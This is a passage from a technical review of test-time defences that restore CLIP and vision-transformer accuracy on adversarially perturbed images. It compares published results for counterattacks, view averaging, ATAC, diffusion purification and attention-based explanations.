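The lowest and highest figures both come from 100 steps of PGD at the same budget, so the attack does not explain the conflict. The models differ, and the number of counterattack steps probably does too. *Beyond False Stability* used five steps. Kim and Um used TTC's default settings, probably two steps, since their clean accuracies of 81.9% on pets and 51.8% on ImageNet are close to those Xing and colleagues report for two steps (83.4% and 49.4%) and far from those for five (64.7% and 34.0%). Li and colleagues may also have used two steps, because their figure under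 the same attack is so similar to Kim and Um's. Xing and colleagues found that attacks at 4/255 need more counterattack steps than weaker ones.

More steps probably account for the rise from about 7% to between 20% and 30% on ViT-B/32. Most of the remaining gap is likely due to the model, since the DataComp version of ViT-L/14 recovers 60.5% with random noise alone. The test for false stability may also contribute. *Beyond False Stability* measured the drift with noise of 2/255 instead of TTC's default of 4/255, but kept the threshold at 0.2. Weaker noise causes less drift, so more images fall below the threshold and receive the counterattack. These explanations are estimates, because no one has varied the model, the number of steps and the noise separately.

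### Stronger attacks need a larger correction

If an attack leaves the feature in a region it can escape, a stronger attack might make escape harder. In ReACT-CLIP, Malik and colleagues held α constant and measured how much noise the anchor needs at different attack budgets. Weak attacks were easiest to correct with little noise, and stronger ones needed progressively more. No single noise level suited all budgets, because the noise needed for a strong attack damages clean and weakly attacked images.

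The defence therefore has to estimate the right amount from the image alone. It adds Gaussian noise of 0.02 and then of 0.05, measures the drift each time, and computes the relative increase:

r = (d_high − d_low) / d_low

Neither drift on its own puts the attack budgets in order, but r generally rises with the budget. False stability makes d_low small and the later instability makes d_high large, so the ratio picks up both. The defence then sets the anchor's noise to

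σ = 0.03 + 0.042 r

For example, if the drift rises from 0.2 to 0.5, r is 1.5 and σ is 0.093. Malik and colleagues fitted this line to four attack budgets on one dataset, Caltech256, and used it unchanged everywhere else.

With the same gate in both cases, robust accuracy on ViT-B/32 under ten-step PGD was:

| Attack budget | Fixed noise of 0.1 | Noise set for each image |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 47.4% | 53.8% |
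| 4/255 | 46.9% | 61.8% |
| 8/255 | 28.1% | 60.6% |
| 16/255 | 10.6% | 60.5% |

Part of ReACT-CLIP's improvement over fixed noise may come from moving the feature further beyond the anchor, although Malik and colleagues attribute all of it to setting the noise for each image. Their fixed-noise results are identical to those they report for DefendCLIP, an earlier defence that they ran with α = 1.2, whereas ReACT-CLIP uses α = 2.

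After correction, the model classifies about as many images correctly under a large perturbation of 16/255 as under one of 4/255, reaching roughly nine-tenths of its clean accuracy. Even the larger attack has therefore not destroyed the information needed for the right answer. Larger perturbations also need more noise to correct, but this is weaker evidence about the geometry, because the cause could be either a wider basin or a perturbation that takes more noise to disrupt.

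Longer attacks, by contrast, seem easier to undo. When Malik and colleagues extended PGD at 4/255 from 10 to 100 steps, AOM's robust accuracy rose from 49.6% to 61.1% and MAC's from 33.3% to 48.6%. The longer test left out three of the twelve datasets, but AOM's clean accuracy changed by only 1.3 points, so the omission probably explains little of the rise. The extra steps fit the perturbation more closely to the undefended model, so any change to the image may disrupt the perturbation more. They may also push the feature further along the direction that these defences reverse.

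## The view that recovery comes from combining many views of the image

An attacker fits a perturbation to one exact image, so the perturbation may stop working when a defence crops, flips or recolours that image. According to this explanation, the model still makes errors on the altered copies, but the errors differ from copy to copy, so pooling the predictions favours the correct class. Averaging recovers a lot of accuracy, as the comparison with TTP showed.

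### What averaging can cancel

Let mᵢ be the margin of view i, meaning the probability of the true class minus that of the wrong class the attack favours. Write it as mᵢ = μ + eᵢ, where μ is the average margin over all the views a defence might draw and eᵢ is the deviation of this particular view. The average prediction over n views then has the margin

μ + (e₁ + … + eₙ) / n

Averaging more views cancels more of the deviations but leaves μ unchanged. It can therefore restore the correct prediction only if the views already favour the right class on average. The alterations have to weaken the attack first, and pooling then makes the result depend less on which views the defence drew.

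If combining views caused most of the recovery, accuracy should depend heavily on the number of views. *R-TPT* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) cut the number from 64 to 16 on a dataset of human actions, and robust accuracy fell only from 41.0% to 40.0%. *SS-TPT* (2026) describes a successor that scores the quality of each view, and it also claims strong robustness with few views. On the DataComp model, averaging the features of several noisy copies recovered no more accuracy than adding noise once.

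The kind of view matters much more. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling* (2021), Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues proposed test-time transformation ensembling (TTE), which averages predictions over flips and crops. Su and Balogh tested it in *ATAC* with nine such views on CLIP ViT-B/32, under ten-step PGD at 4/255. TTE's robust accuracy averaged 6.6% on the seven datasets that Li and colleagues also used. Li and colleagues averaged over views made with AugMix, which blends several random distortions of an image, and reached 34.0% on the same datasets and model.

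The length of their attack, 100 steps instead of ten, explains little of the gap. R-TPT, which both groups tested, scores 29.4% on these datasets under the shorter attack and 34.5% under the longer one. The number of views doesn't seem to explain the gap either, since R-TPT lost little accuracy with a quarter of its views. Mild flips and crops probably leave so much of the attack intact that μ stays negative for most images.

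Pooling views also adds little to models trained on attacked images. Pérez and colleagues started from a model that already classified 55.3% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. Crops alone changed this accuracy by −0.3 to +0.4 points, and the best combination of flips and crops added 1.2. Flipping helped even a model trained without flipped images, so the benefit does not depend on training with them. Sheng and colleagues found that averaging over views raised robust accuracy from 13.1% to 19.8% for TeCoA, the version of CLIP fine-tuned on attacked images. Attacks on these models seem to cause errors that most views share.

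### Selecting the confident views

A random crop may miss the object and show only background. Many defences therefore keep only the views whose predictions have the lowest entropy, on the assumption that an uninformative view gives an uncertain prediction. The example below has two classes, cat and dog, and three views of an attacked picture of a cat. Each number is the predicted probability of "cat".

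| Case | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | Plain average | Lowest-entropy view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60, cat | 0.90, cat |
| B | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.48, dog | 0.90, cat |
| C | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.47, dog | 0.02, dog |

In case A, averaging and selection both give the right answer. In case B, two crops show mostly background, and the model classifies both as "dog" with low confidence, which is enough to make the averaged prediction "dog". Selection discards these crops because their entropies are 0.56 and 0.61, compared with 0.33 for view 2, so the final prediction is "cat".

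In case C, the attack still works on view 1, where the model assigns almost all the probability to the wrong class. The model predicts "cat" for the other two views, but view 1 outweighs them in the average. Selecting low-entropy views makes the error worse, because view 1 has by far the lowest entropy, at 0.10. A majority vote would have given the right answer.

Case C is a realistic danger with CLIP because its probabilities are so sensitive to small differences in similarity that it can easily misclassify a view with high confidence. The candidates usually also include the unaltered attacked image, and Sheng and colleagues note that this image is likely to be selected because CLIP's wrong prediction for it is confident.

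### How R-TPT tunes the prompt and weights the views

R-TPT builds on test-time prompt tuning (TPT), a method for unattacked images that adjusts the text prompt to lower the entropy of the averaged prediction. Sheng and colleagues split that entropy into two parts. With pᵢ for the prediction on view i and p̄ for the average over n selected views,

H(p̄) = (1/n) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) + (1/n) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

The first part is the average entropy of the individual views. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, so it is large when the views differ from their average. In case C the total is 0.69, of which 0.44 comes from the views' average entropy and 0.25 from their divergence.

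Lowering the total moves the average further in the direction it already leans, which in case C is towards "dog". It also pushes the wrong views hardest. Measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between a view's two probabilities), the push towards "dog" is over ten times as strong on views 2 and 3 as on view 1, which is already nearly certain.

R-TPT drops the disagreement term and lowers only the average of the individual entropies. Each view's prediction then moves towards its own most probable class, so views 2 and 3 move towards "cat". View 1 still pulls towards "dog", but less than half as strongly as either of the others, because a nearly certain prediction has little entropy left to reduce. The method takes a single gradient step on four learned vectors, which start as the words "a photo of a", and leaves the image features unchanged.

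R-TPT then pools the predictions of all the views, including those it did not use for tuning. It scores the reliability of view i by the average cosine similarity between its feature and those of its K nearest neighbours among the views:

rᵢ = (1/K) Σₖ cos(fᵢ, fₖ)

A softmax turns these scores into weights. Sheng and colleagues give an example in which the attacked original, an outlier among its own altered copies, gets a weight close to zero. They do not mention using a temperature. Without a temperature, a view whose reliability is 0.4 lower than another's would still get two-thirds as much weight, and every weight would look small because the weights of all 64 images sum to one.

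Their ablation uses CLIP with a ResNet50 encoder, not a vision transformer, and a weak attack of seven steps at 1/255. The results are averages over eight datasets:

| Averaging over views | Reliability weights | Prompt tuning | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 2.4% | 53.2% |
| no | no | yes | 3.6% | 55.2% |
| yes | no | no | 41.3% | 50.6% |
| yes | no | yes | 44.3% | 53.3% |
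| yes | yes | no | 44.3% | 51.6% |
| yes | yes | yes | 45.8% | 53.7% |

(All the robust averages are up to about two points too high. For the aircraft dataset, the published tables give the same accuracy under attack as on clean images, even without a defence, which is almost certainly a copying error.)

Averaging the views accounts for 38.9 of the 43.4 points recovered. Tuning the prompt without averaging recovers almost nothing, and TPT scores 0.0% with ViT-B/16 on all seven of the other datasets. The attacked feature is evidently too far from the right class name for a small change in the prompt to correct the prediction, so the defence has to use the features of the altered views.

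The ablation does not test the change of objective that the argument depends on, because no row pools the views and tunes the prompt with the old objective. The row with tuning alone has exactly the same figures as TPT, which uses the old objective. Prompt tuning helps once the views are pooled, but the table cannot show whether this is because the disagreement term was dropped.

In tests on vision transformers by Li and colleagues, R-TPT's additions improve on plain averaging by 1.0 point with ViT-B/32, 8.1 with ViT-B/16 and 7.1 with ViT-L/14. MTA, which looks for the densest cluster of view features, does worse than plain averaging on the two stronger models, at 27.4% against 31.8% for ViT-B/16 and 39.9% against 42.5% for ViT-L/14. Agreement among views is therefore an unreliable guide to the right answer, as expected if the attack survives in many of them.

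*TAPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier defence, makes 63 random crops and flips of the image, adds the original, and keeps the most confident tenth of these views. It then tunes visual prompts, alone or together with text prompts, to reduce the entropy of the averaged prediction and to match the statistics of the views' features to values computed in advance on ImageNet. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with perturbations of up to 1/255, tuning both kinds of prompt separately raises ViT-B/16's average accuracy by 36.6 points from 17.2%. The starting prompts had already been trained on attacked images, and visual prompts change the image feature itself, so TAPT's success is weak evidence that pooling views restores accuracy by itself.

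### ATAC and the direction in which the views move

Su and Balogh's method, augmentation-based test-time adversarial correction (ATAC), uses the views without asking them to vote. It makes five views of the image: a horizontal flip and rotations of 15 and 30 degrees in each direction. For each view it computes the drift from the original feature f, and then the average drift:

dᵢ = fᵢ − f,  d̄ = (1/5) Σᵢ dᵢ

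It measures how well the drifts agree in direction by averaging the cosine similarity between each dᵢ and d̄. In clean images the drifts scatter, while in attacked images they point largely the same way. If the average similarity exceeds 0.85, ATAC replaces the feature with

f + 7d̄

and rescales it to length one. Otherwise it leaves the feature alone. (The printed formulas define the drift with the opposite sign, which would push the feature away from the views. The version here follows the paper's explanation.)

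Averaged over 13 datasets with ViT-B/32, ATAC's robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255 is 80.9%, compared with 33.1% for R-TPT and 8.6% for TTE. Undefended CLIP classifies only 62.6% of clean images correctly, and ATAC lowers that to 60.2%.

ATAC and TTE both use a handful of simple geometric changes to the image, but TTE averages the predictions for the resulting views, while ATAC uses their features to correct the attacked image's feature. The correction has the same form as noise-anchored feature correction, with the average feature of the views as the anchor and α = 7. With a step this large, it reverses the attack's displacement whenever the views undo more than a seventh of it. ATAC can therefore move the feature in the right direction even when every view is misclassified, in which case TTE's average would also be wrong.

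ATAC's accuracy under attack exceeds CLIP's on clean images, so, like CSR, it may be exploiting the attacker's use of the true label. Su and Balogh tested this idea by varying how much the attack depends on the label. On six datasets, where undefended CLIP classifies about 61% of clean images correctly, the averages were:

| Attack | No defence | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD at 4/255 | 0.0% | 81.4% |
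| PGD at 127.5/255 | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| PGD that stops at the first misclassification | 0.0% | 54.1% |
| Moves the feature away from its clean position, ignoring class names | 10.0% | 37.5% |
| Steers the feature towards a chosen wrong class | 0.2% | 35.4% |

The second attack can change colour values by up to half their full range, yet ATAC corrects more of its errors than those of the standard attack. This is easier to explain if the views reveal the direction of the attack than if they recover the object from the picture. When the attack does not push directly away from the true class, robust accuracy falls to less than half. The remaining 35% or so is similar to what averaging over stronger views recovers, and is a better estimate of how much the views contribute on their own.

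Su and Balogh also varied the views, on samples from five datasets. The standard flip and rotations gave 76.6%. Ten fixed views did worse, at 66.4%, applying random flips and rotations only half the time gave 33.1%, and five random colour changes gave 2.7%. Colour changes leave the perturbation aligned with the model's patches, so their poor result fits the idea that geometric changes disrupt a perturbation by moving it. But the threshold stayed at 0.85 throughout, so ATAC may have left most images uncorrected when their drifts were less consistent. Switching off the threshold would separate the two explanations.

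### How much of TTP's recovery comes from its views

Li and colleagues credit TTP's border with restoring attention, and their ablation seems to support this. Adding the fixed border to undefended CLIP raises accuracy from 0.0% to 37.5% for ViT-B/32 and 38.0% for ViT-B/16. The border appears to account for nearly all of the recovery.

The main results suggest a different starting point. Plain averaging over views, with no border at all, already reaches 34.3% and 31.8%. Measured from there, the gains are much smaller:

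| Step | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over views, no border | 34.3% | 31.8% |
| Fixed border | 37.5% (+3.2) | 38.0% (+6.2) |
| Trained border and similarity weights | 39.7% (+2.2) | 42.9% (+4.9) |

By this measure, the views account for 86% of the recovery with ViT-B/32 (34.3 of 39.7 points) and 74% with ViT-B/16 (31.8 of 42.9). The fixed border contributes 8% and 14% respectively, and the remaining parts contribute 6% and 11%. Training the border's colours helps more than weighting the views. Training adds 1.5 points with ViT-B/32 and 2.8 with ViT-B/16, while weighting adds 0.8 and 1.5, when each is added separately to the fixed border.

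This split holds only if the row with the fixed border pools the same views as plain averaging, which Li and colleagues do not state. The row seems to pool some views, since training the border requires them. The paper also describes the similarity weights as "additional weighting" applied to low-entropy views, which implies that the other rows weight those views equally. If so, the border's 3.2 and 6.2 points may include some benefit from selecting confident views.

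It is also unclear which views the baseline averages. Li and colleagues say it averages all of them, while Hai and colleagues report the same robust accuracies for a baseline that they say averages only the selected ones.

If the row instead reports results for a single padded image, one padded copy would recover more accuracy than dozens of unpadded views together, and combining views could hardly be the main explanation. Anyone can check which images the row uses in TTP's public code. A more informative experiment would test one view and 64 views, each with and without a border.

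### Whether altered views also restore attention

Even if most of TTP's recovery comes from its views, the attention account could still explain why those views help. Cropping removes background that may have drawn attention, and moving the picture changes how the perturbation falls on the patches. The altered views might therefore work because attention returns to the object, and padding might add a little more of the same effect. Hai and colleagues obtained a large gain by using attention to guide the alterations and weight the views, which is compatible with this explanation.

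If the border mainly helped by returning attention to an object, TTP should improve on plain averaging most where there is a distinct object to find. With ViT-B/32, the improvement is 8.5 points on pets and 6.9 on Caltech101, but only 3.6 on textures and 2.2 on satellite images, as the account predicts. With ViT-B/16 the pattern disappears. The improvement is 12.3 points on satellite images and 10.9 on textures, compared with 7.6 on Caltech101. (Accuracy on Caltech101 was already high, which left less room for improvement.)

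One could test the reply directly by taking many views of the same attacked image and comparing the attention maps of the views the model classifies correctly with those of the views it gets wrong. If the maps looked alike in both groups, returning attention to the object would not explain why the model classifies some views correctly. If the correct views had better maps, that would support the attention account, but the maps might have improved because altering the image weakened the perturbation.

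## What generative purification does to an attacked image

Diffusion purification alters an image far more than a crop or a flip does, because a diffusion model redraws the whole image before the classifier processes it. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. It can generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned such a model into a defence called DiffPure. It first mixes the attacked image xₐ with Gaussian noise n:

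x_t = √α xₐ + √(1 − α) n

The more noise the defence adds, the smaller α becomes. DiffPure stops adding noise at 10% of the model's noise schedule on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet, so the main content of the image survives. The model then removes the noise gradually, adding a little fresh noise at each step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

Recovery is almost complete against an attack designed without knowledge of the defence. For a ResNet-50 attacked at 4/255 on ImageNet, DiffPure raises accuracy from 0.0% to 67.0%, compared with 67.8% on purified clean images. DiffPure takes about 17 seconds per image, compared with 0.06 seconds for the classifier alone.

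### The usual explanation

The usual explanation is that the added noise overwhelms the adversarial perturbation, and the generative model then recovers something close to the clean image. *Purify++* (Zhang, Luo and Zhang, 2023) describes the hope that the model will return the noisy image to a point near the clean one that receives the same label. A weaker version of the explanation is only that purified images, as a group, resemble clean images.

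Nie, Guo and colleagues prove two theorems about their method, but these support the explanation less than they seem to. The first shows that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as noise increases. The same would hold for pictures of cats and pictures of dogs, since enough noise makes any two sets of images alike. Also, the theorem covers only the noisy images, while the classifier receives the reconstructed ones.

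The second theorem limits how far the purified image x̂ can lie from the clean image x:

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + terms that grow with the amount of noise

This limit is at least ‖δ‖, the size of the original perturbation, so it allows the purified image to be further from the clean image than the attacked image was.

### Purified images lie further from the clean ones

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured how far attacked images were from the clean ones before and after purification. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, a PGD attack at 8/255 moved images an average distance of 1.08 from the clean ones. Adding noise increased that distance to 8.98, and removing the noise reduced it only to about 3.6. The largest change to any pixel value grew from 0.03 to 0.32. On ImageNet, the average distance rose from 3.5 to 17.7.

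The model removes most of the noise that the defence added, but the remaining difference is much larger than the attack. It also has little to do with the attack, because random noise of the same size led to almost the same final distance. Purification brought images nearer to the originals only when the starting disturbance was large. Random noise of 32/255, for example, went from a distance of 4.0 to 3.8. (The published table labels this row 16/255, but its largest pixel change of 0.125 corresponds to 32/255.)

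Pixel distance can be misleading, since shifting an image by one pixel changes many values but hardly alters its appearance, so Liu and Wei also compared CLIP features. Ten steps of purification moved the features closer to those of the clean image, while 150 steps of the standard method moved them further away but gave much better protection.

### How much depends on secret noise

DiffPure uses new random noise on each run, so its output for the same image varies. Liu and Wei found that this randomness caused about 170 times as much variation in the output as small changes to the input did.

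The purifier's randomness makes a defence-aware attack difficult. The attacker computes a gradient through the purifier with one set of random draws, but the defence later uses another. A standard remedy, expectation over transformation, averages the gradient over many draws. The resulting perturbation is fitted to the purifier's average behaviour and may still work poorly against the draws used in the test.

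To remove this obstacle, Liu and Wei fixed the random seeds so that the attack and the test used identical noise.

| Test | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, ResNet-50, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, new noise | 86.0% | 67.2% |
| Attacked images, new noise | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| Attacked images, new noise, gradient averaged over 15 draws | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Attacked images, same noise in attack and test | 23.7% | 29.5% |

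They regard the bottom row as genuine robustness and attribute the rest to randomness that weakens the attacker's gradients. By this measure, only a third of the 71.9% on CIFAR-10 is genuine. The ImageNet attack approximated the purifier's gradient because the full calculation was too computationally demanding, so a stronger attack would probably lower the 29.5%.

New noise matters because a perturbation depends strongly on the noise draws used to compute it. Perturbations computed for two different sets of draws had an average correlation of 0.08. Averaging the gradient raised the correlation with the fixed-noise attack to only 0.17. In Liu and Wei's model of the attack, a perturbation succeeds only if it points close enough to one harmful direction. They tested this on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier by gradually turning perturbations from random directions towards the harmful one. For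 most images, accuracy dropped abruptly at some point. The region of successful attacks is therefore fairly large and continuous, and weak random noise rarely moves an attacked image out of it. CLIP's failure to recover under noise of 4/255 is consistent with this.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, also gave the attacker knowledge of the random draws. They compared the standard purifier with a version that adds random noise at the start but removes it deterministically. An attacker who knew the initial noise defeated the second version almost completely. The standard purifier kept much of its robustness until the attacker also knew the noise used during reconstruction. If the initial noise protected both mainly by masking the perturbation, revealing it should have weakened both about equally.

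Still, "genuine" is a questionable label for the fixed-noise result, because a defender can keep the random draws secret and a real attacker would then have to work without them. Fixing the noise takes away the protection that secrecy really provides, but also protection that a better attack could remove without knowing the draws. The fall from 71.9% to 59.3% when the attacker averages gradients shows that at least some of the lost protection is of the second kind.

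The split also applies only to defence-aware attacks. An attacker who ignores the purifier computes no gradient through it, so the purifier's randomness cannot distort the attacker's gradient. Nearly all the recoveries on CLIP, and DiffPure's rise from 0.0% to 67.0%, were measured against attacks that ignore the purifier, so they need a different explanation.

### How compression can restore the label

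Suppose that, with its noise fixed, a purifier acts on images near a clean image x according to

f(x + δ) = a + 0.25 δ

Let a be the purifier's output for the clean image x. Suppose a is 3.6 away from x and the attack δ has length 1. After purification, the attacked image is only 0.25 away from a but at least 3.35 away from x, more than three times as far as before.

If the classifier labels a correctly and only a change of length 0.4 or more could cause an error, it will also label the purified attacked image correctly. An attacker who knew the purifier would need a perturbation of length at least 1.6, since 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4.

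A defence can therefore restore the label without restoring the image. The view that defences erase the perturbation is only partly right for diffusion purification, which shrinks the difference between the clean and attacked images when both receive the same noise but does not bring back the original picture. Contrastive spectral rectification also restores labels without restoring the image, but through a different mechanism.

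Liu and Wei call the factor of 0.25 in this example the compression rate. For a small change η, it is

CR = ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖

with the same noise in both runs of f. They average it over random changes of the same size as the attack. A lower rate means stronger compression. On CIFAR-10, the standard purifier with 100 steps had a rate of 0.231, so it shrank the difference between nearby images to less than a quarter.

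They compared this rate with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how closely the features of two sets of images match. Purification does lower the FID between attacked and clean images, as the distribution explanation predicts. But if that were why accuracy recovers, the methods with the lowest FID should be the most robust. The table gives six of the fifteen combinations they tested, with robust accuracy measured under fixed noise:

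| Purifier | Steps | FID | Compression rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No initial noise | 20 | 0.150 | 0.355 | 3.5% |
| Standard | 50 | 0.154 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
| Random noise only at the start | 100 | 0.145 | 0.281 | 10.9% |
| Standard | 100 | 0.140 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| No initial noise | 100 | 0.184 | 0.195 | 34.9% |
| No initial noise | 150 | 0.201 | 0.177 | 43.0% |

The most robust of the six purifiers has the worst FID. Ranking the six by compression rate gives the same order as ranking them by robustness, with only two small exceptions across the full fifteen. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that image quality matters little for purification. With 25 steps, a more accurate numerical method improved the FID of newly generated images from 22.4 to 3.7 but raised robust accuracy only from 88.04% to 88.07%.

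The results without initial noise are especially hard to reconcile with the usual explanation that added noise drowns out the perturbation. At 100 steps, leaving out that noise raises fixed-noise accuracy from 23.7% to 34.9%. Adding the same noise to a clean and an attacked image shifts both equally, and the accompanying rescaling only shrinks the difference between them to about 90% of its original size. Nearly all the compression of that difference happens while the model removes noise.

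### Predicting accuracy from compression

Robust accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as the compression rate changes, rising steeply as the rate falls through about 0.2. Liu and Wei attribute this shape to the classifier. Each image has a smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. A purifier with compression rate c reduces an attack of size ε to about cε, so the defence should succeed on images for which that smallest perturbation is larger than cε.

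They measured these thresholds on purified clean CIFAR-10 images and used them to predict accuracy under attack. At 100 steps, the predicted accuracy for the standard purifier was 26.0%, and the measured accuracy was 23.7%. Without initial noise, the prediction was 40.9% and the measured value was 34.9%. With random noise only at the start, the prediction was 10.6% and the measured value was 10.9%.

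Two of the predictions are too high, perhaps because the compression rate is an average over random changes, while an attacker can look for changes that the purifier compresses less. On ImageNet, the predicted accuracy for the standard method is 42.2%, compared with 29.5% in the fixed-noise test. The settings may have differed, however, since clean accuracy was 73.6% in one case and 68.5% in the other.

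The strength of compression should depend on direction. Each denoising step moves an image towards more probable images. In a simplified model where images follow a Gaussian distribution, a step of size h multiplies a difference between two images by

1 − h / σᵢ²

where σᵢ² is the variance of natural images in that direction. With h = 0.001, a hundred steps leave 90% of a difference in a direction with variance 1, but only about 0.003% where the variance is 0.01. The purifier therefore removes changes that natural images rarely show and preserves those that resemble ordinary variation between pictures.

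An attacker should do better against purification with smooth, low-frequency changes that are close to natural image statistics. *TARO* reports a test of DiffBreak, an attack that makes such changes, in which it reduced the robust accuracy of two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. DiffBreak does not use the usual limit on how much each pixel can change, so larger changes may also have contributed. Nie, Guo and colleagues, who developed DiffPure, acknowledge a related weakness in their method, which cannot defend against changes to an image's colours.

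### What carries over to vision transformers

Liu and Wei attacked only two classifiers, both convolutional: WideResNet-28-10 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet images. *On enhancing the robustness of Vision Transformers* (2023) places a diffusion purifier in front of a ViT, and the original DiffPure experiments included DeiT-small. They used AutoAttack at 4/255 on 512 ImageNet images, with the purifier included in the attack:

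| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-small | 73.6% | 43.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 67.8% | 40.9% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 71.2% | 44.4% |

All three classifiers keep about 60% of their clean accuracy, so their type makes little difference here. The robust accuracies are probably too high. DiffPure's first reported result on CIFAR-10 was 70.6%, but Liu and Wei cite two later evaluations that put it at about 46%. The defence-unaware test on ImageNet covered only ResNet-50, so DeiT-small has no directly comparable recovery figure.

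The findings about distance and compression should carry over well to ViTs, because they describe what the purifier does before the image reaches a classifier. The effect of random noise on the attacker's gradients is less certain to carry over, since those gradients also pass through the classifier.

How much accuracy a given amount of compression restores depends on how small a perturbation can fool the classifier. A purifier with a compression rate of 0.25 would reduce an attack of 4/255 to about 1/255, which is still enough to fool undefended CLIP ViT-B/16 if the attacker knows the purifier's noise and can control the perturbation that remains. The standard purifier's measured rate on ImageNet is 0.147, which would leave about 0.6/255. An attacker who ignores the purifier can't control what remains, so CLIP could recover much more accuracy. One could estimate the fixed-noise accuracy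 without attacking the purifier by measuring its compression rate and then finding the smallest perturbations that fool the ViT on purified clean images.

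## Whether attention shift is a cause or a symptom

Attention maps that improve along with accuracy cannot show why a defence works, because anything that weakens the perturbation also tends to return attention to the object. Showing that attention shift is a cause requires evidence that the shifted attention weights produce the wrong answer and that the defence works by restoring them.

### Four ways to measure an attention shift

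Researchers use at least four kinds of picture as attention maps, and two of them contain no attention weights at all.

The simplest is the class token's raw attention in one layer, averaged over the layer's H heads:

aⱼ = (1/H) Σₕ Aₕ(class, j)

Aₕ(class, j) is the attention weight from the class token to token j in head h. Averaging these weights over heads leaves out the value vectors, and opposite changes in different heads can cancel out. From the second layer on, each token also contains information from other patches, so the weight on token j does not measure attention to patch j alone.

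Attention rollout follows information through the layers. Sun, Nwodo and colleagues (2024), in *ViTGuard*, use it to detect attacked images, because raw attention does not accurately reflect how much each token matters to the classification. Each token keeps its previous content when attention adds something new, so rollout mixes a layer's weights Wₗ with the identity matrix I and multiplies the results through the layers:

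Rₗ = (0.5 Wₗ + 0.5 I) Rₗ₋₁

The map is the class token's row of Rₗ. The equal split is a convention, and a real layer may add much more or much less than it keeps. Rollout also leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, and it gives the same map for every class.

Grad-CAM, a method from convolutional networks, starts from the score of a chosen class. It averages the gradient of that score with respect to feature channel k over all locations, which gives a channel weight gₖ, and then computes for each location j

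Mⱼ = max(0, Σₖ gₖ Fₖⱼ)

where Fₖⱼ is the strength of channel k at location j. For vision transformers, Aldahdooh and colleagues take the features and gradients from the last attention block and rearrange them into the grid of patches. The map discards evidence against the class. It also depends on which class one chooses. If someone draws the clean map for "goose" and the attacked map for the wrong class that the model now predicts, the two can differ simply because they concern different classes.

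Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, define a fourth map for CLIP. It is the match between each patch's feature fⱼ and the text feature g(t) of the correct class:

Mⱼ = fⱼ · g(t)

"Text-guided attention" is a map of how well the encoder's output for each patch, fⱼ, matches the text, enlarged to the size of the image and normalised. Because the map is computed from the encoder's outputs, it can change while every attention weight stays the same. It can also miss a real change, since some forms of normalisation remove the difference when an attack lowers the match by the same amount everywhere.

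### The dispute over attention as an explanation

Researchers disagree about whether even an accurate map of attention weights explains a prediction. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe et al., 2025) lists Jain and Wallace (2019) and Serrano and Smith (2019) among those who argue that attention fails to reflect a model's reasoning. Others have tried to make attention more informative, for example by making it sparse or aligning it with concepts.

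The sceptics have a good argument based on how attention is computed. If the weights change by Δaⱼ and the values stay the same, the output changes by Σⱼ Δaⱼvⱼ. The weight changes add up to zero, so if the tokens that lose weight have the same value as those that gain it, the output does not change. Moving weight from one patch of sky to another could therefore change the attention map a lot while barely affecting the prediction.

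Attention weights determine how much of each token's value vector enters a layer's output, so a large shift in attention between tokens with very different values must affect that layer, while an equally large shift between tokens with similar values may have little effect. The size of a shift in the attention map is therefore a poor measure of its effect unless the values are also known.

For adversarial attacks, the question is narrower than in the general dispute. We only need to know whether the change in attention accounts for the change in the model's answer, not why the model classified the clean picture as a goose.

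### How far attention moves under attack

Aldahdooh and colleagues (2021) published rollout and Grad-CAM maps in which the effect of an attack extends beyond the object. They show this in example images, including a goose and a dog, but give no statistic over the dataset. In the same examples, the perturbation falls mainly on the object, and the model's features already differ after the first attention block. The attack therefore corrupts the object's content as well as spreading attention.

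The attacks in these examples limit the number of changed pixels or the total change, which favors changing influential pixels. Standard PGD limits the change to each pixel separately, so it can also change the background without reducing the change allowed on the object. Its perturbations may therefore be less concentrated on the object.

Yu and colleagues also show example images for CLIP ViT-B/32. Under attack, the highlighted region in the text-guided map moves away from an animal's head, from the correct object to a wrong one, or into the background, and sometimes it nearly disappears. Since this map measures how well patch features match the class name, the examples could equally show that the features at the object no longer match it.

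Sun and colleagues provide evidence over whole datasets. They redraw a random half of each image's patches with a masked autoencoder, a network that fills in missing parts of an image. One detector measures how far the class token's rollout attention moves between the original and redrawn images, and another measures how far the token's feature vector moves. The table gives the AUROC for ViT-B/16, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

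| Attack | Dataset | Distance in attention | Distance in class-token features |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| PGD | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Carlini–Wagner | CIFAR-10 | 0.922 | 0.991 |
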